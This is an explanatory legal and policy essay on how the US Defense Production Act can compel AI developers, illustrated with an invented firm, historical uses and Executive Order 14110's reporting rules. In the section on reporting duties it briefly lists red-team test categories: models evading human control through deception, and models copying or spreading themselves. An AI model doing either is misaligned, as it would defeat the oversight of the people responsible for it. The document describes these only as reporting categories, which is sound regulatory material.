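# The Defense Production Act and AI developers: compulsion where government contracts do not reach

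## What the Defense Production Act can compel, and why government contracts leave a gap

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a United States federal law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Congress passed it in September 1950, during the Korean War, and has periodically renewed most of it since. Under the Act, the government can move its orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue, lend money to expand production, and require companies to hand over information. Administrations have used it for purposes as different as missile production and baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In October 2023 President Biden used it to require AI developers to report on their largest models, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic, the company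 that makes the Claude models.

Officials turn to the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to compel AI developers because the government's usual purchase contracts bind only companies that are willing to sell to it.

### A firm with no federal customers

An agency that buys access to an AI model can write conditions into the contract, as any large customer can. This contract leverage depends on the seller wanting the work.

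Consider an invented company, Larkspur. It is a frontier developer, meaning that it trains some of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and it lives on consumer subscriptions and on fees from businesses that build products with its models. It has no federal customers and has never looked for any. Suppose every federal agency now adopts the same five conditions for AI vendors:

- Government testers get access to a model before its public release.
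- The vendor reports serious security incidents within three days.
- The vendor guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a stated standard.
- Federal auditors may inspect the vendor's records of training and testing.
- The agency may use the model for any lawful purpose, even one that the vendor's usage policy forbids. A usage policy is the set of terms in which a developer tells customers what they may not do with its models.

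Larkspur owes the government none of this. It must still obey criminal law, export controls and any statute that Congress or a state passes for AI developers. But it can release its next model without showing it to a federal tester, and if someone steals the weights, it has no contractual duty to tell an agency. Agencies also cannot easily impose these conditions through a third party. If a defense contractor builds a product on Larkspur's model, the agency can tell the contractor to pass the conditions on to its suppliers, but Larkspur can then decline to sell to the contractor.

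The same gap exists, to a lesser degree, for developers that hold federal contracts. A developer will accept conditions as long as the work is worth more to it than the burden of meeting them, and one that earns the great majority of its revenue elsewhere can give up the contract over a single term it finds intolerable. That term is most likely to be the condition on lawful use, since it requires the company to give up its own rules.

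The government, then, lacks both knowledge of what Larkspur is building and the product itself. The Act has separate powers for each, in different titles and with different limits. Three of its original seven titles survive: Title I on priorities and allocations, Title III on expanding production, and Title VII, which contains general provisions and some important powers. The other four ended in 1953, and Congress removed them from the statute in 2009.

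### Title I: priority, required acceptance, allocation

Title I opens with section 101 of the Act, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4511 under the heading *Priority in contracts and orders*. Its first subsection contains three powers that are easy to confuse.

If the president deems a contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", he can require the supplier to perform it ahead of any other contract. A chipmaker with one production line, a commercial order due on Monday and a defense order due on Tuesday has to fill the defense order on time, even if that delays the commercial one. On its own, this power to set priorities applies only when the supplier already has the government's order.

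Required acceptance does not depend on an existing contract. To assure priority, the president may make "any person he finds to be capable of their performance" accept such orders and perform them ahead of others. The government could therefore order from Larkspur, which has signed nothing, if the president found it capable of the work. It could not draft Larkspur's engineers, because Congress excluded contracts of employment. The power also exists "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which may matter if a company has plenty of spare capacity and refuses on principle, since an order usually needs priority only when other orders compete for the same capacity.

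Allocation does not require a purchase order. The president may distribute "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he deems necessary or appropriate for national defense. He could, for example, tell a data-center operator to reserve part of its computing capacity for military work. Congress added "services" to this clause only in 1991. It may be the most important word in the clause for AI, because developers commonly sell access to a model running on machines they control rather than a copy of the model.

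In daily practice, the government mostly uses its powers to require suppliers to accept its orders and give them priority. The Commerce Department's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (15 C.F.R. part 700) applies these powers to military and energy programs, emergency preparedness, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. An agency marks its purchase with a priority rating, which makes it a rated order. SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), which the chip manufacturer wrote for its suppliers and staff, describes two ratings. DO orders go ahead of all unrated orders, including those from government agencies, and DX orders go ahead of DO orders too. Between two orders with the same rating, the earlier one goes first. A supplier must accept a rated order unless the regulations provide a ground for rejecting it.

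Section 101(b) bars the president from using these powers "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he makes two findings. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs for it without dislocating the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

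Some accounts, including the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), treat this scarcity finding as a condition on all of Title I. The statute's wording is narrower, and its history supports the narrower reading. In 1953 Congress kept the priority and allocation powers for defense production and generally ended them for the civilian market, with an exception for shortages. Presidents have also read the condition narrowly. President Trump's March 2020 order finding that ventilators and protective equipment met the section 101(b) criteria also let the health secretary control their distribution in the civilian market.

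If the Defense Department sends Larkspur a rated order for its own use of a model, no one has to show that AI models are scarce. If the president wanted to decide which hospitals, banks and utilities could use Larkspur's model, and in what order, he would need the findings, including the one on scarcity. It is hard to call a model scarce when the company can serve another customer by renting more machines, though the machines themselves might qualify.

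### Title III and section 708: offers a firm can decline

Title III lets the president guarantee private loans, lend directly, buy goods, commit to future purchases, and pay subsidies to expand production that national defense needs. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for activities under the Act since fiscal 2020, by the Congressional Research Service's count, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, with chemicals, strategic materials and munitions among the main items. Congress controls Title III more closely than Title I. The president generally has to notify the responsible committees before making loans or guarantees that total more than $50 million, and purchases and subsidies under section 303 that total more than the same amount need an act of Congress.

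Title III does not compel anyone. The government can attach terms to a loan, as it can to a purchase, but Larkspur can avoid them by raising its money from private investors. Title III therefore leaves the same gap as procurement. It could matter for a developer that needs power plants or chip factories more than it needs independence, but that developer would be agreeing to the terms voluntarily.

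Section 708, in Title VII, is also optional. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements and plans of action among private companies, including direct competitors, and Larkspur could decline to join. Participants get a defense against antitrust suits over what they do to carry out the agreement, but they must accept government supervision. Under the executive order that governs the Act's use, the Secretary of Homeland Security writes the procedural rules, with the Attorney General's approval and after the Attorney General has consulted the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Rival AI developers could use such an agreement to exchange warnings about attacks on their models, or to settle on a common test, with less fear of an antitrust suit.

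### Section 705: the power to demand information

Larkspur could not avoid section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*), which lets the president obtain information from "any person". Congress did not limit the power to government suppliers, licensed firms or owners of defense plants.

The President may obtain information, require reports and record-keeping, inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property", and take sworn testimony. He may do so "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A regulation suits a standing duty on a whole class of companies, such as quarterly reporting. A subpoena goes to a particular person, and a court can enforce it. "Otherwise" leaves room for less formal instruments, such as a mandatory survey sent by post.

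The President can use this power only to obtain information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. In 1950 that suggested information needed to run the Act's other programs. An official placing priority orders for steel, for example, needs to know who has steel. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power includes gathering information for industry studies that assess whether the US industrial base can support national defense. The government could then base a demand on a study alone, without planning a rated order or loan. Whether such a study can include a continuing series of reports about an AI model's dangers is a serious question, because those reports look less like an assessment of industrial capacity than a census of machine tools does.

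Congress also required the president to issue regulations ensuring that officials use the power only after a "competent authority" has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and only when it is assured that no federal or other responsible agency already has "adequate and authoritative data". Suppose Commerce wants to know how much computing Larkspur used to train its latest model. Someone with authority must first set down what the inquiry covers and why, and check that no other agency can supply the figure. If Larkspur had already given it to the Energy Department, the company could object on that ground. These steps make an aimless search of a company's files harder to defend, but they do not let Larkspur refuse because it dislikes the purpose.

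If Larkspur ignored a subpoena, the government could ask a federal district court to order it to testify or produce the documents, and the court could punish disobedience as contempt. Willfully failing to comply with section 705 or its regulations is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000 in 1992 and has not changed it since. The fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, so the prison term, which applies to individuals, is the more serious criminal penalty. Court orders would probably put more pressure on the company than either penalty, because section 705 sets no dollar limit on contempt sanctions. Under section 706, a court that is satisfied that someone has violated the Act, or is about to, grants an injunction or other order without requiring the government to post a bond.

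Companies get some protection in return. If Larkspur asks for confidential treatment, or the president considers the material confidential, officials may not publish or disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The rule has an obvious weakness, since the president both demands the information and decides whether it can be disclosed. An official who willfully breaks the rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that willfully withholds information. A company can send a certified copy of its records instead of the originals, and a witness under subpoena may have a lawyer and keep a record of the testimony.

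Section 705 covers some of the five contract conditions better than others. Its text clearly covers federal inspection of training records. It also clearly covers a duty to report incidents, provided the government can tie that duty to the Act's purposes. Pre-release testing is harder to fit. An AI model might count as "property" open to inspection, but Congress wrote that language with factories in mind, and testing a model for dangerous abilities goes well beyond looking at it. The section does not cover the condition on guarding weights. Officials could use it to find out exactly how Larkspur protects its weights, but not to order better protection.

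### Who wields the powers

The Act gives its powers to the president, who has delegated most of the work to federal departments. Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in March 2012, governs this delegation and is reproduced in full in a note to the U.S. Code's *Civilian personnel*. It divides the Title I powers by type of resource. Agriculture is responsible for food, Energy for energy, Health and Human Services for health resources, Transportation for civil transportation, and Defense for water. The Secretary of Commerce is responsible for all other resources, including AI models and the computers that run them.

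The Pentagon does not control priorities for software or weapons parts in its own right, but Commerce has delegated to it the authority to put priority ratings on Pentagon contracts, according to the defense industry association NDIA. The executive order also requires a cabinet secretary to determine in writing that a program is necessary or appropriate for national defense before anyone uses the ordinary priority or allocation powers for it. The Secretary of Defense makes this determination for military production, the Secretary of Energy for energy, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for everything else. The requirements are stricter for controlling general civilian distribution, where the responsible secretary must make a scarcity finding and the president himself must approve it.

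The order's definition of "national defense" extends beyond the armed forces to military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, aid to foreign militaries, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. An official who wanted to order Larkspur's model to help defend the electric grid could easily meet that definition.

A compulsory order to Larkspur might begin with the Secretary of Defense determining in writing that a military program needs the work. A Pentagon contracting officer, using authority delegated by Commerce, would then send Larkspur a purchase order with a DO rating. Larkspur would have to accept the order unless it could show one of the regulatory grounds for rejection, and would have to fill it ahead of commercial orders if they conflicted.

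Information demands usually come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that administers the priorities rules and runs industry surveys under section 705. Executive Order 13603 tells Commerce to analyze the industrial base and gives each agency the Title VII powers it needs to carry out its tasks under the Act. The order's list of functions that carry the subpoena power covers priorities, allocations and Title III, but leaves out the industry analyses. The list is introduced by the word "include", so it may not be exhaustive, though a company resisting a survey subpoena would surely raise the omission. A president could fix this by adding a sentence to the order, since he can change these delegations. In 2020, President Trump set aside the 2012 delegations to give the health secretary authority over pandemic supplies.

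### The sunset clause

Most of the Act is temporary. Section 717, the sunset clause, ends Titles I, III and VII on a fixed date, apart from four sections that the U.S. Code lists as exceptions under *Termination of chapter*. The permanent sections relevant here are section 708, under which the government can invite Larkspur into a voluntary agreement, and section 721, under which it reviews foreign investment in American companies. The sunset clause covers every power that could make Larkspur supply a model or answer questions about one.

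Congress keeps the rest of the Act in force by postponing its end date. It had reauthorized provisions of the Act at least 53 times by late 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, sometimes for five or six years and sometimes for days. In the autumn of 1990, one extension moved the date from 30 September to 5 October, and the next moved it to 20 October. Recent extensions have also been short, giving the Act four end dates in under fifteen months. It was due to end on 30 September 2025 and briefly lapsed before Congress revived it until 30 January 2026. The annual defense bill then moved the date to 30 September 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) replaced that date with 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the resulting stopgap law,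 which extended defense production authorities among others, in early September, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026).

Contracts and other obligations that parties entered into under the Act before expiry remain valid, so a company cannot drop an order it has already accepted. The government can also still sue or prosecute over earlier violations. Congress has also backdated renewals. The law it passed in August 1991 took effect as of 20 October 1990, the day the previous extension ran out, and the renewal of October 1992 reached back to 1 March of that year. A company that refused an order during a gap might later be treated as if there had been no gap, although the Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws would protect it from prosecution.

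Section 705 gives the president the information power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Yet section 705 belongs to Title VII and is not among the four exceptions, so it appears to expire on the sunset date, before the two additional years can run. I think most lawyers would agree that the stronger reading is that the power lasts the additional two years, because otherwise the phrase would have no effect.

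A company that received a new demand during a lapse would still have a reasonable objection. The demand must serve the enforcement or administration of the Act, and once Titles I and III have ended, little remains to administer beyond old contracts and old violations. The two-year tail is a stronger basis for auditing those than for opening a new study of AI developers.

| Power | What the government can demand | Does it need the firm's consent? |
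|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federal contract | Whatever terms both sides agree | Yes |
| Priority, section 101(a) | Performance of defense orders ahead of all others | No |
| Required acceptance, section 101(a) | That a capable firm take and fill a defense order | No |
| Allocation, section 101(a) | Distribution of materials, services and facilities on set conditions; a scarcity finding comes first if the aim is to control the general civilian market | No |
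| Title III | Nothing; it offers loans, guarantees, purchases and subsidies | Yes |
| Voluntary agreements, section 708 | Nothing; it offers antitrust protection to firms that join | Yes |
| Information, section 705 | Reports, records, inspection and sworn testimony, once officials have defined scope and purpose | No |

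## 1950 to 2022: how the Act was used before it was applied to AI

Congress wrote the Act for a war economy. It let President Truman put military orders first, allocate materials, requisition equipment, and control wages and prices, as Bell recounts in *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, a history from the Army War College. Allocation mostly concerned metals. From 1951, under the Controlled Materials Plan, federal officials divided the supply of steel, copper and aluminum between military programs and the rest of the economy. A manufacturer generally needed an allotment before a mill would fill its order.

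Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, James Baker (2021) reported no apparent use after that war except to designate aircraft in advance for a reserve air fleet. President Trump's April 2020 memorandum allocating certain scarce medical resources to domestic use, cited by the Congressional Research Service (2020) in a note on the pandemic, may be another exception. Even so, an official who wanted to allocate chips or cloud computing today would have to look back to the steel allocations of 1951 for a large precedent.

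Rated orders are routine by comparison. The Defense Department puts the lower DO rating on about 300,000 contracts a year, according to Baker. The department has used the Act for missile defense, the B-2 bomber and updates to Air Force One, according to *What is the Defense Production Act, and how is it being used*, an explainer by GAO, Congress's audit agency. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the Act for contracts to house and feed people in Puerto Rico and restore their electricity.

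In 2001, Eric Fygi, then acting general counsel of the Energy Department, described to senators how the Act is normally used. A machine-tool maker, busy because Detroit automakers are retooling, tells a company that builds F-16s to wait until next year. The maker already sells such tools and has no objection to the customer, so the government uses the Act only to change the delivery date.

### California, 2001: suppliers who had stopped selling

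The companies that sold natural gas to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) in January 2001 were closer to Larkspur's position, because some of them had decided not to sell. PG&E supplied gas and electricity to northern and central California. The state had frozen PG&E's electricity rates while wholesale power cost as much as 30 cents a kilowatt-hour, and the company had run up $6.6 billion in debts. Its gas business could still recover its costs, but suppliers feared the whole company would become insolvent. On 9 January a supplier that provided about 14 percent of the gas for homes and small businesses stopped selling to PG&E. Others followed, and PG&E lost about a quarter of its baseload supply for the month.

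PG&E appealed to President Clinton on 12 January, and Governor Gray Davis did the same the next day. On 19 January, the day before he left office, Clinton authorized the Energy Secretary to use the Act. The secretary ordered the companies that had sold gas to PG&E in the previous 30 days to keep supplying it. The Bush administration extended the order, which expired on 6 February.

Fygi (2001), in *Statement of Eric J. Fygi*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, explained why the government's other statute for gas emergencies, the Natural Gas Policy Act, was not enough. It let officials authorize emergency purchases and set fair prices, but the department's lawyers concluded that it did not let officials compel a sale. The Defense Production Act did, and the lawyers read it as covering new orders as well as existing contracts, which was useful because some suppliers' contracts might have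 just run out. To show a link to national defense, they pointed to the military and space installations in PG&E's territory. They also relied on section 101(c), a separate power over energy supplies that requires a finding of scarcity.

Senator Phil Gramm, the Texas Republican who chaired the Banking Committee, held a hearing three days after the order expired. He called the Act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law", according to the transcript in the committee's *The California Energy Crisis and Use of the Defense Production Act* (2002). He said the government had forced companies to sell on terms they would never have accepted, with no guarantee of payment.

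Gramm's best evidence was a letter in which PG&E's chief executive told the governor that the shortage was "credit-based" and that enough gas was available for delivery to California. Gramm argued that if such a shortage justified using the Act, a president could order companies to supply any large regional buyer with bad credit. Fygi replied that the cause of a shortage did not affect the government's authority. Gramm also asked whether the department had studied how the gas would reach the defense sites. Fygi said that it had a list of the sites but no such study, which the law would have required only if the department had used the allocation power. He added that courts give great deference to a president's findings of this kind.

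Gramm had worried about payment, but PG&E paid every supplier in full and on schedule. His legal objections are harder to dismiss. The department had compelled unwilling sellers, relying on a list of bases and its own reading of the statute. The courts have said little about such readings. Baker found a "surprising lack of litigation" under the Act outside foreign-investment reviews, with most of the leading cases dating from the 1950s.

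### General Motors, March 2020: an order during contract talks

President Trump's order to General Motors (GM) is probably the best-known modern use of Title I, but the company was already doing what he ordered. On 18 March 2020 a coalition of chief executives introduced GM to Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker near Seattle. GM had people at Ventec's plant the next day, and then began work on making Ventec's machines at an auto-electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana.

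Ventec, not GM, was negotiating with the government. A Ventec executive told Krisher (2020), in *Trump issues order in effort to force General Motors to produce ventilators*, that FEMA had repeatedly asked the company since 22 March how many ventilators it could build and at what price, but had not settled on a number. On 26 March the New York Times reported that the administration had balked at a price of $1 billion for as many as 80,000 machines, according to Roll Call's *Trump blasts GM over ventilator production to combat the coronavirus* (2020).

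On 27 March Trump complained on Twitter that GM had promised 40,000 ventilators quickly, was now offering 6,000 in late April, and wanted "top dollar". GM said it would go ahead with production in Kokomo anyway. Trump invoked the Act hours later, according to Law360's *Trump Wields Wartime Law For GM To Make Ventilators* (2020). In the White House's *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding General Motors Company* (2020), he directed the health secretary to use "any and all authority" under the Act to make GM accept, perform and prioritize contracts for however many ventilators the secretary thought appropriate. The order set no price or date. In a White House statement Trump called the talks productive but said GM was "wasting time", and he told reporters the government might not need "the full activation".

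GM and Ventec said the order changed nothing because they were already working as fast as they could, but Peter Navarro, Trump's manufacturing adviser, said GM had "dragged its heels for days" before committing the investment (Krisher, 2020, *How GM's ventilator plan went from Trump praise to doghouse within days*). By Sunday, 29 March, Trump was praising the company again, and the two sides were working out how many ventilators the government would buy.

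The health department announced the contract on 8 April. The $489.4 million order covered 30,000 ventilators by the end of August, with 6,132 due by 1 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act (DPA) and the COVID-19 Pandemic*. If Trump had described GM's earlier offer correctly, the contract secured about as many early machines as the offer he had complained about, but a month later. Each ventilator cost about $16,300, while Ventec's machines generally sold for about $18,000. The lower price is weak evidence that the order won a discount, because Ventec said it had already offered the machines at distributor cost and had cheaper versions available.

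The order may have hurried the government's own buyers, who had been unable to decide how many ventilators to buy. It had a clearer effect on GM's suppliers. Because the contract was rated, GM could require priority from the companies that made its parts, and the health secretary, Alex Azar, cited help with supplies as a reason for the rating. Companies that received awards under the Act in the pandemic generally told GAO that it gave them timely access to materials. Officials told GAO that by September 2020 agencies had received nearly all of the roughly 181,000 ventilators they had bought on rated contracts. This evidence does not show whether the government could have used the Act to get ventilators from a company that refused to make them.

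### Industry surveys and the 2021 request to chip makers

The government has used section 705 more quietly. When another agency asks for a study of an industry, BIS surveys the companies in it, usually with an electronic questionnaire. Baker wrote that the questionnaire may ask about employment, research, suppliers, manufacturing processes, customers, finances and business strategy. It may also cover matters such as data security. A company that willfully ignores a mandatory survey risks the fine and prison term in section 705. BIS treats all the answers as confidential.

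The published studies cover subjects including rare earths, the C-17 transport aircraft and underwater acoustics, and a 1994 study assessed artificial intelligence in the United States. BIS received two public comments when it proposed its current survey rules in 2015. The survey power had attracted more concern in 1992, when President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act and warned that using the power in peacetime could "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses.

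The best-documented questionnaire from these years was voluntary. In 2021 a chip shortage idled American car plants, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo suspected that some buyers were hoarding chips. Her staff had spent months asking companies how they allocated their chips, but many had refused to share business data. On 23 September she announced a questionnaire with a 45-day deadline. She said in *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data* (Leonard 2021) that she had warned the industry she did not want to do anything compulsory, but that if companies did not comply "they'll leave me no choice".

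The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) appeared the next day. BIS addressed it to foreign as well as domestic companies throughout the supply chain, from chip designers and equipment makers to the manufacturers that put chips in their products. It asked producers for:

- the chips they made, with annual sales for 2019 to 2021;
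- the products with the largest order backlogs, and the top three customers for each with their share of its sales;
- lead times in 2019 and at present, and typical and current inventories, all in days;
- how they divided up supply when demand exceeded capacity.

The notice asked buyers which chips were hardest to get, how many they expected to receive in the next six months, and whether suppliers had gone back on promised deliveries. It set no penalty for not responding. It invited companies to mark business secrets as confidential and to file a public version without them.

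Lawmakers and executives in Taiwan and South Korea resisted the request for supply chain data, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). On 21 October the Commerce Department said that Intel, GM, Infineon and SK Hynix planned to be forthcoming. The department might still make the request compulsory, depending on the number and quality of the responses, according to Reuters' *U.S. says firms may meet chip data request* (2021). Raimondo then called the chief executives of the major chip producers. On 8 November, the deadline, she said that they had all promised the data, and she repeated the threat to compel it, according to Bloomberg's *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data*.

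The threat and the calls got most of the companies to answer after months of meetings had failed. But Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC) and Samsung both left out customer information, which Raimondo needed to find out where the chips were going. Samsung said that its contracts required this and that it had consulted the Commerce Department first, which suggests that the department settled for less than it had asked for. The department had reason to settle, since it was not clear, as Leonard noted, how Raimondo would use the Act to get the information, and a demand for customer lists held in Taiwan or South Korea would have been harder to enforce than one to an American company.

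### Baker's proposal for AI

Baker, a law professor and former judge, had described this kind of leverage in April 2021, five months before Raimondo's request. He wrote that the availability of a power is sometimes enough to get a result through consultation, without anyone invoking it. His example was the Biden administration's work on COVID-19 vaccines. The administration had told industry it was ready to use the Act, worked out needs with the companies, and put priority ratings on supply contracts instead of using allocation. The chip request partly supports his point, but it also shows that companies may give only as much as they think will satisfy the official making the threat.

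Baker wanted the government to think about how the Act could apply to AI before a crisis arrived. He considered section 705 clear and strong, and thought it might prove as important for AI as Title I. Officials could use section 705 to learn what companies were researching and to forecast breakthroughs. Under Title I, the government could reserve chip-making capacity or get priority access to cloud computing. Under Title III, it could pay for an American source of the advanced lithography machines that only one Dutch company made, or guarantee purchases of labeled data for training military and intelligence systems. Baker did not recommend using all of these powers at once, and would have kept allocation for an emergency such as a war or a rival country's sudden and decisive lead in AI.

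Baker found the statute unclear in several places that matter for AI. Section 101 lets the president require performance "under contracts or orders", which might mean only those that already exist, but also "acceptance", which seems to include new ones. The Energy Department had taken the broader view in 2001, but Baker thought the text and the Commerce regulations could support either, especially for a product that a company does not ordinarily supply. Nobody had tested what "manner", "conditions" and "extent" mean in the allocation clause, and Baker suspected that the clause's breadth made presidents hesitate to use it. He also asked whether an order under the Act could override health and safety laws, a question that had come up in April 2020, when Trump invoked the Act to keep meatpacking plants open.

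Baker expected lawsuits if officials used the Act against companies outside the traditional defense industry. Companies might argue that the demand had too little to do with national defense, that it violated their rights under the First, Fourth or Fifth Amendment, or that the power had lapsed through disuse. The last argument might have some force against allocation but would be hard to make against priority ratings or industry surveys.

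He thought Congress should amend the Act if it went too far, rather than leave the courts to work out its limits in an emergency. He wanted a debate on how far the government should inquire into private AI research and what safeguards it should add. Congress did not have to renew the Act until 2025, and President Biden used section 705 on AI developers before then, in October 2023.

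## October 2023 to September 2024: reporting duties for AI developers

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of its provisions instructed federal agencies on their own work on AI, but Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on their largest models. Larkspur would have had to report once its training plans were big enough, even though it had no federal customers.

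The order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), did not bind any company by itself but gave the secretary 90 days to impose the duties. They were meant to ensure and verify "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Supply statutes usually deal with availability, while verifying that a product is safe is more often a regulator's job. Critics soon asked whether the Act covered it.

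### The models and machines that counted

The duties concerned "dual-use foundation models". A model met the definition if it had five features:

- It learned from broad data.
- It generally used self-supervision, which means learning from raw material (by predicting the next word of a text, for example) without human labels.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
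- It was applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performed at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws against many targets; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards. If Larkspur trained its model to refuse questions about pathogens, the model still counted if it had the underlying ability.

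The last feature creates a practical problem, because a developer can find out what a model can do only by testing it, and the government wanted reports while training was under way or still being planned. So the order covered "potential" dual-use foundation models and used the amount of computing as a stand-in for danger. Commerce was to set the technical conditions after consulting the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to keep them up to date. Until it set them, interim thresholds applied.

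The main threshold was more than 10^26 operations in training. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one basic arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point, but the order also counted steps on whole numbers. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. This lower threshold fits the definition badly, because a model that reads only genetic sequences may be small and have few uses outside biology, yet the interim rule covered "any model" above the threshold.

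Any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power. A cluster met the threshold if its machines were in one data center, were linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The thresholds for models and clusters fit together. A cluster that runs at exactly 10^20 operations per second performs 10^26 operations in a million seconds:

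10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, and 10^6 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 11.6 days.

Real training runs are much slower than the theoretical maximum, and at a third of full speed the same cluster would need about 35 days. It would reach the biological threshold in under 17 minutes at full speed.

If Larkspur owned a cluster a tenth as fast, it would not have to report the hardware, but it would have to report a model trained on it for 116 days at full speed. If it rented time on a large cluster instead, the owner would report the machines and Larkspur would report the model. Officials could then compare the two sets of reports and ask what a cluster was being used for if no developer had declared a training run on it.

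### Models that have crossed the line

When Biden signed the order, the threshold was higher than the computation used to train almost any existing model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of the reporting threshold. In April 2024 the group projected that the top models would pass 10^26 operations that year if training computation kept growing fourfold annually.

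By mid-2025, Epoch's list of large models included two with estimates above the threshold. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 operations, which would take the 10^20 cluster about 53 days at full speed, and rates that estimate as high-precision. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but labels the figure speculative and thinks the true number probably lies between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model may have stayed under the threshold. Both models came out in 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order, but the reporting duty could have applied to their developers earlier because it covered ongoing and planned training as well as finished models.

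Other models may also have crossed the 10^26 threshold. Developers often publish too little to calculate a model's training computation directly, so Epoch infers it from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose true figures it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If its low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is too low by that factor, the model is above the threshold. Epoch gives no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given how fast training runs have grown, more models have very probably passed 10^26 since mid-2025, but any list of them would consist mostly of estimates. Under the reporting duties, developers would have had to tell the government which models passed the threshold.

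A fixed compute threshold also covers more companies each year. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the order's, and Epoch had found 33 publicly disclosed models above that level by mid-2025. Epoch concluded that regulators who rely on such thresholds must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. The order allowed for this by requiring regular updates to the technical conditions.

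### What developers had to report

Companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models, or had shown an intent to, had to provide information "on an ongoing basis" about three matters:

- their current and planned training, including the physical and cybersecurity protections around it;
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they were protected;
- the results of relevant red-team tests, with a description of what the company had done in response.

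Red-teaming means structured attempts to find a system's flaws, often by people acting as attackers. The order called for these results to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, which had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write it. Until the guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop or use, could discover and exploit software flaws, could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or could copy or spread itself.

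The reporting duty covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted." If Larkspur had tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, it had to give the government the results, even embarrassing ones, but section 4.2 did not require it to run such a test.

### The separate rules for cloud providers

Subsections 4.2(c) and (d) of the order, which rested on a different statute, also required Commerce to propose regulations for American companies that rent out computing power. These companies would have to report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that might help in malicious cyber activity. They would also have to stop supplying any foreign reseller that did not pass on the same information, and make sure that resellers checked their foreign customers' identities.

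Biden based the cloud rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president economic powers in a declared national emergency with a foreign source. He relied on the emergency that President Obama had declared over cyberattacks in 2015. His covering letter to the Speaker of the House reports only the cloud provisions under that statute and does not mention the duties on developers. The cloud rules are easy to confuse with those duties because they used the same threshold, 10^26 operations, as an interim trigger.

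The cloud rules were meant to make providers report on their foreign customers, while the Defense Production Act rules made developers report on themselves. Larkspur, an American company, could therefore train its model on rented American machines without triggering the cloud rules. The cloud rules rest on the emergency statute, which does not depend on the Defense Production Act's sunset clause, so they could remain in force if that act lapsed and the government lost its legal basis for questioning Larkspur.

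### The January 2024 survey

On 26 January 2024, two days before Commerce's 90-day deadline, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The date appears in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), BIS's Federal Register notice of a proposed rule that would have made the reports regular.

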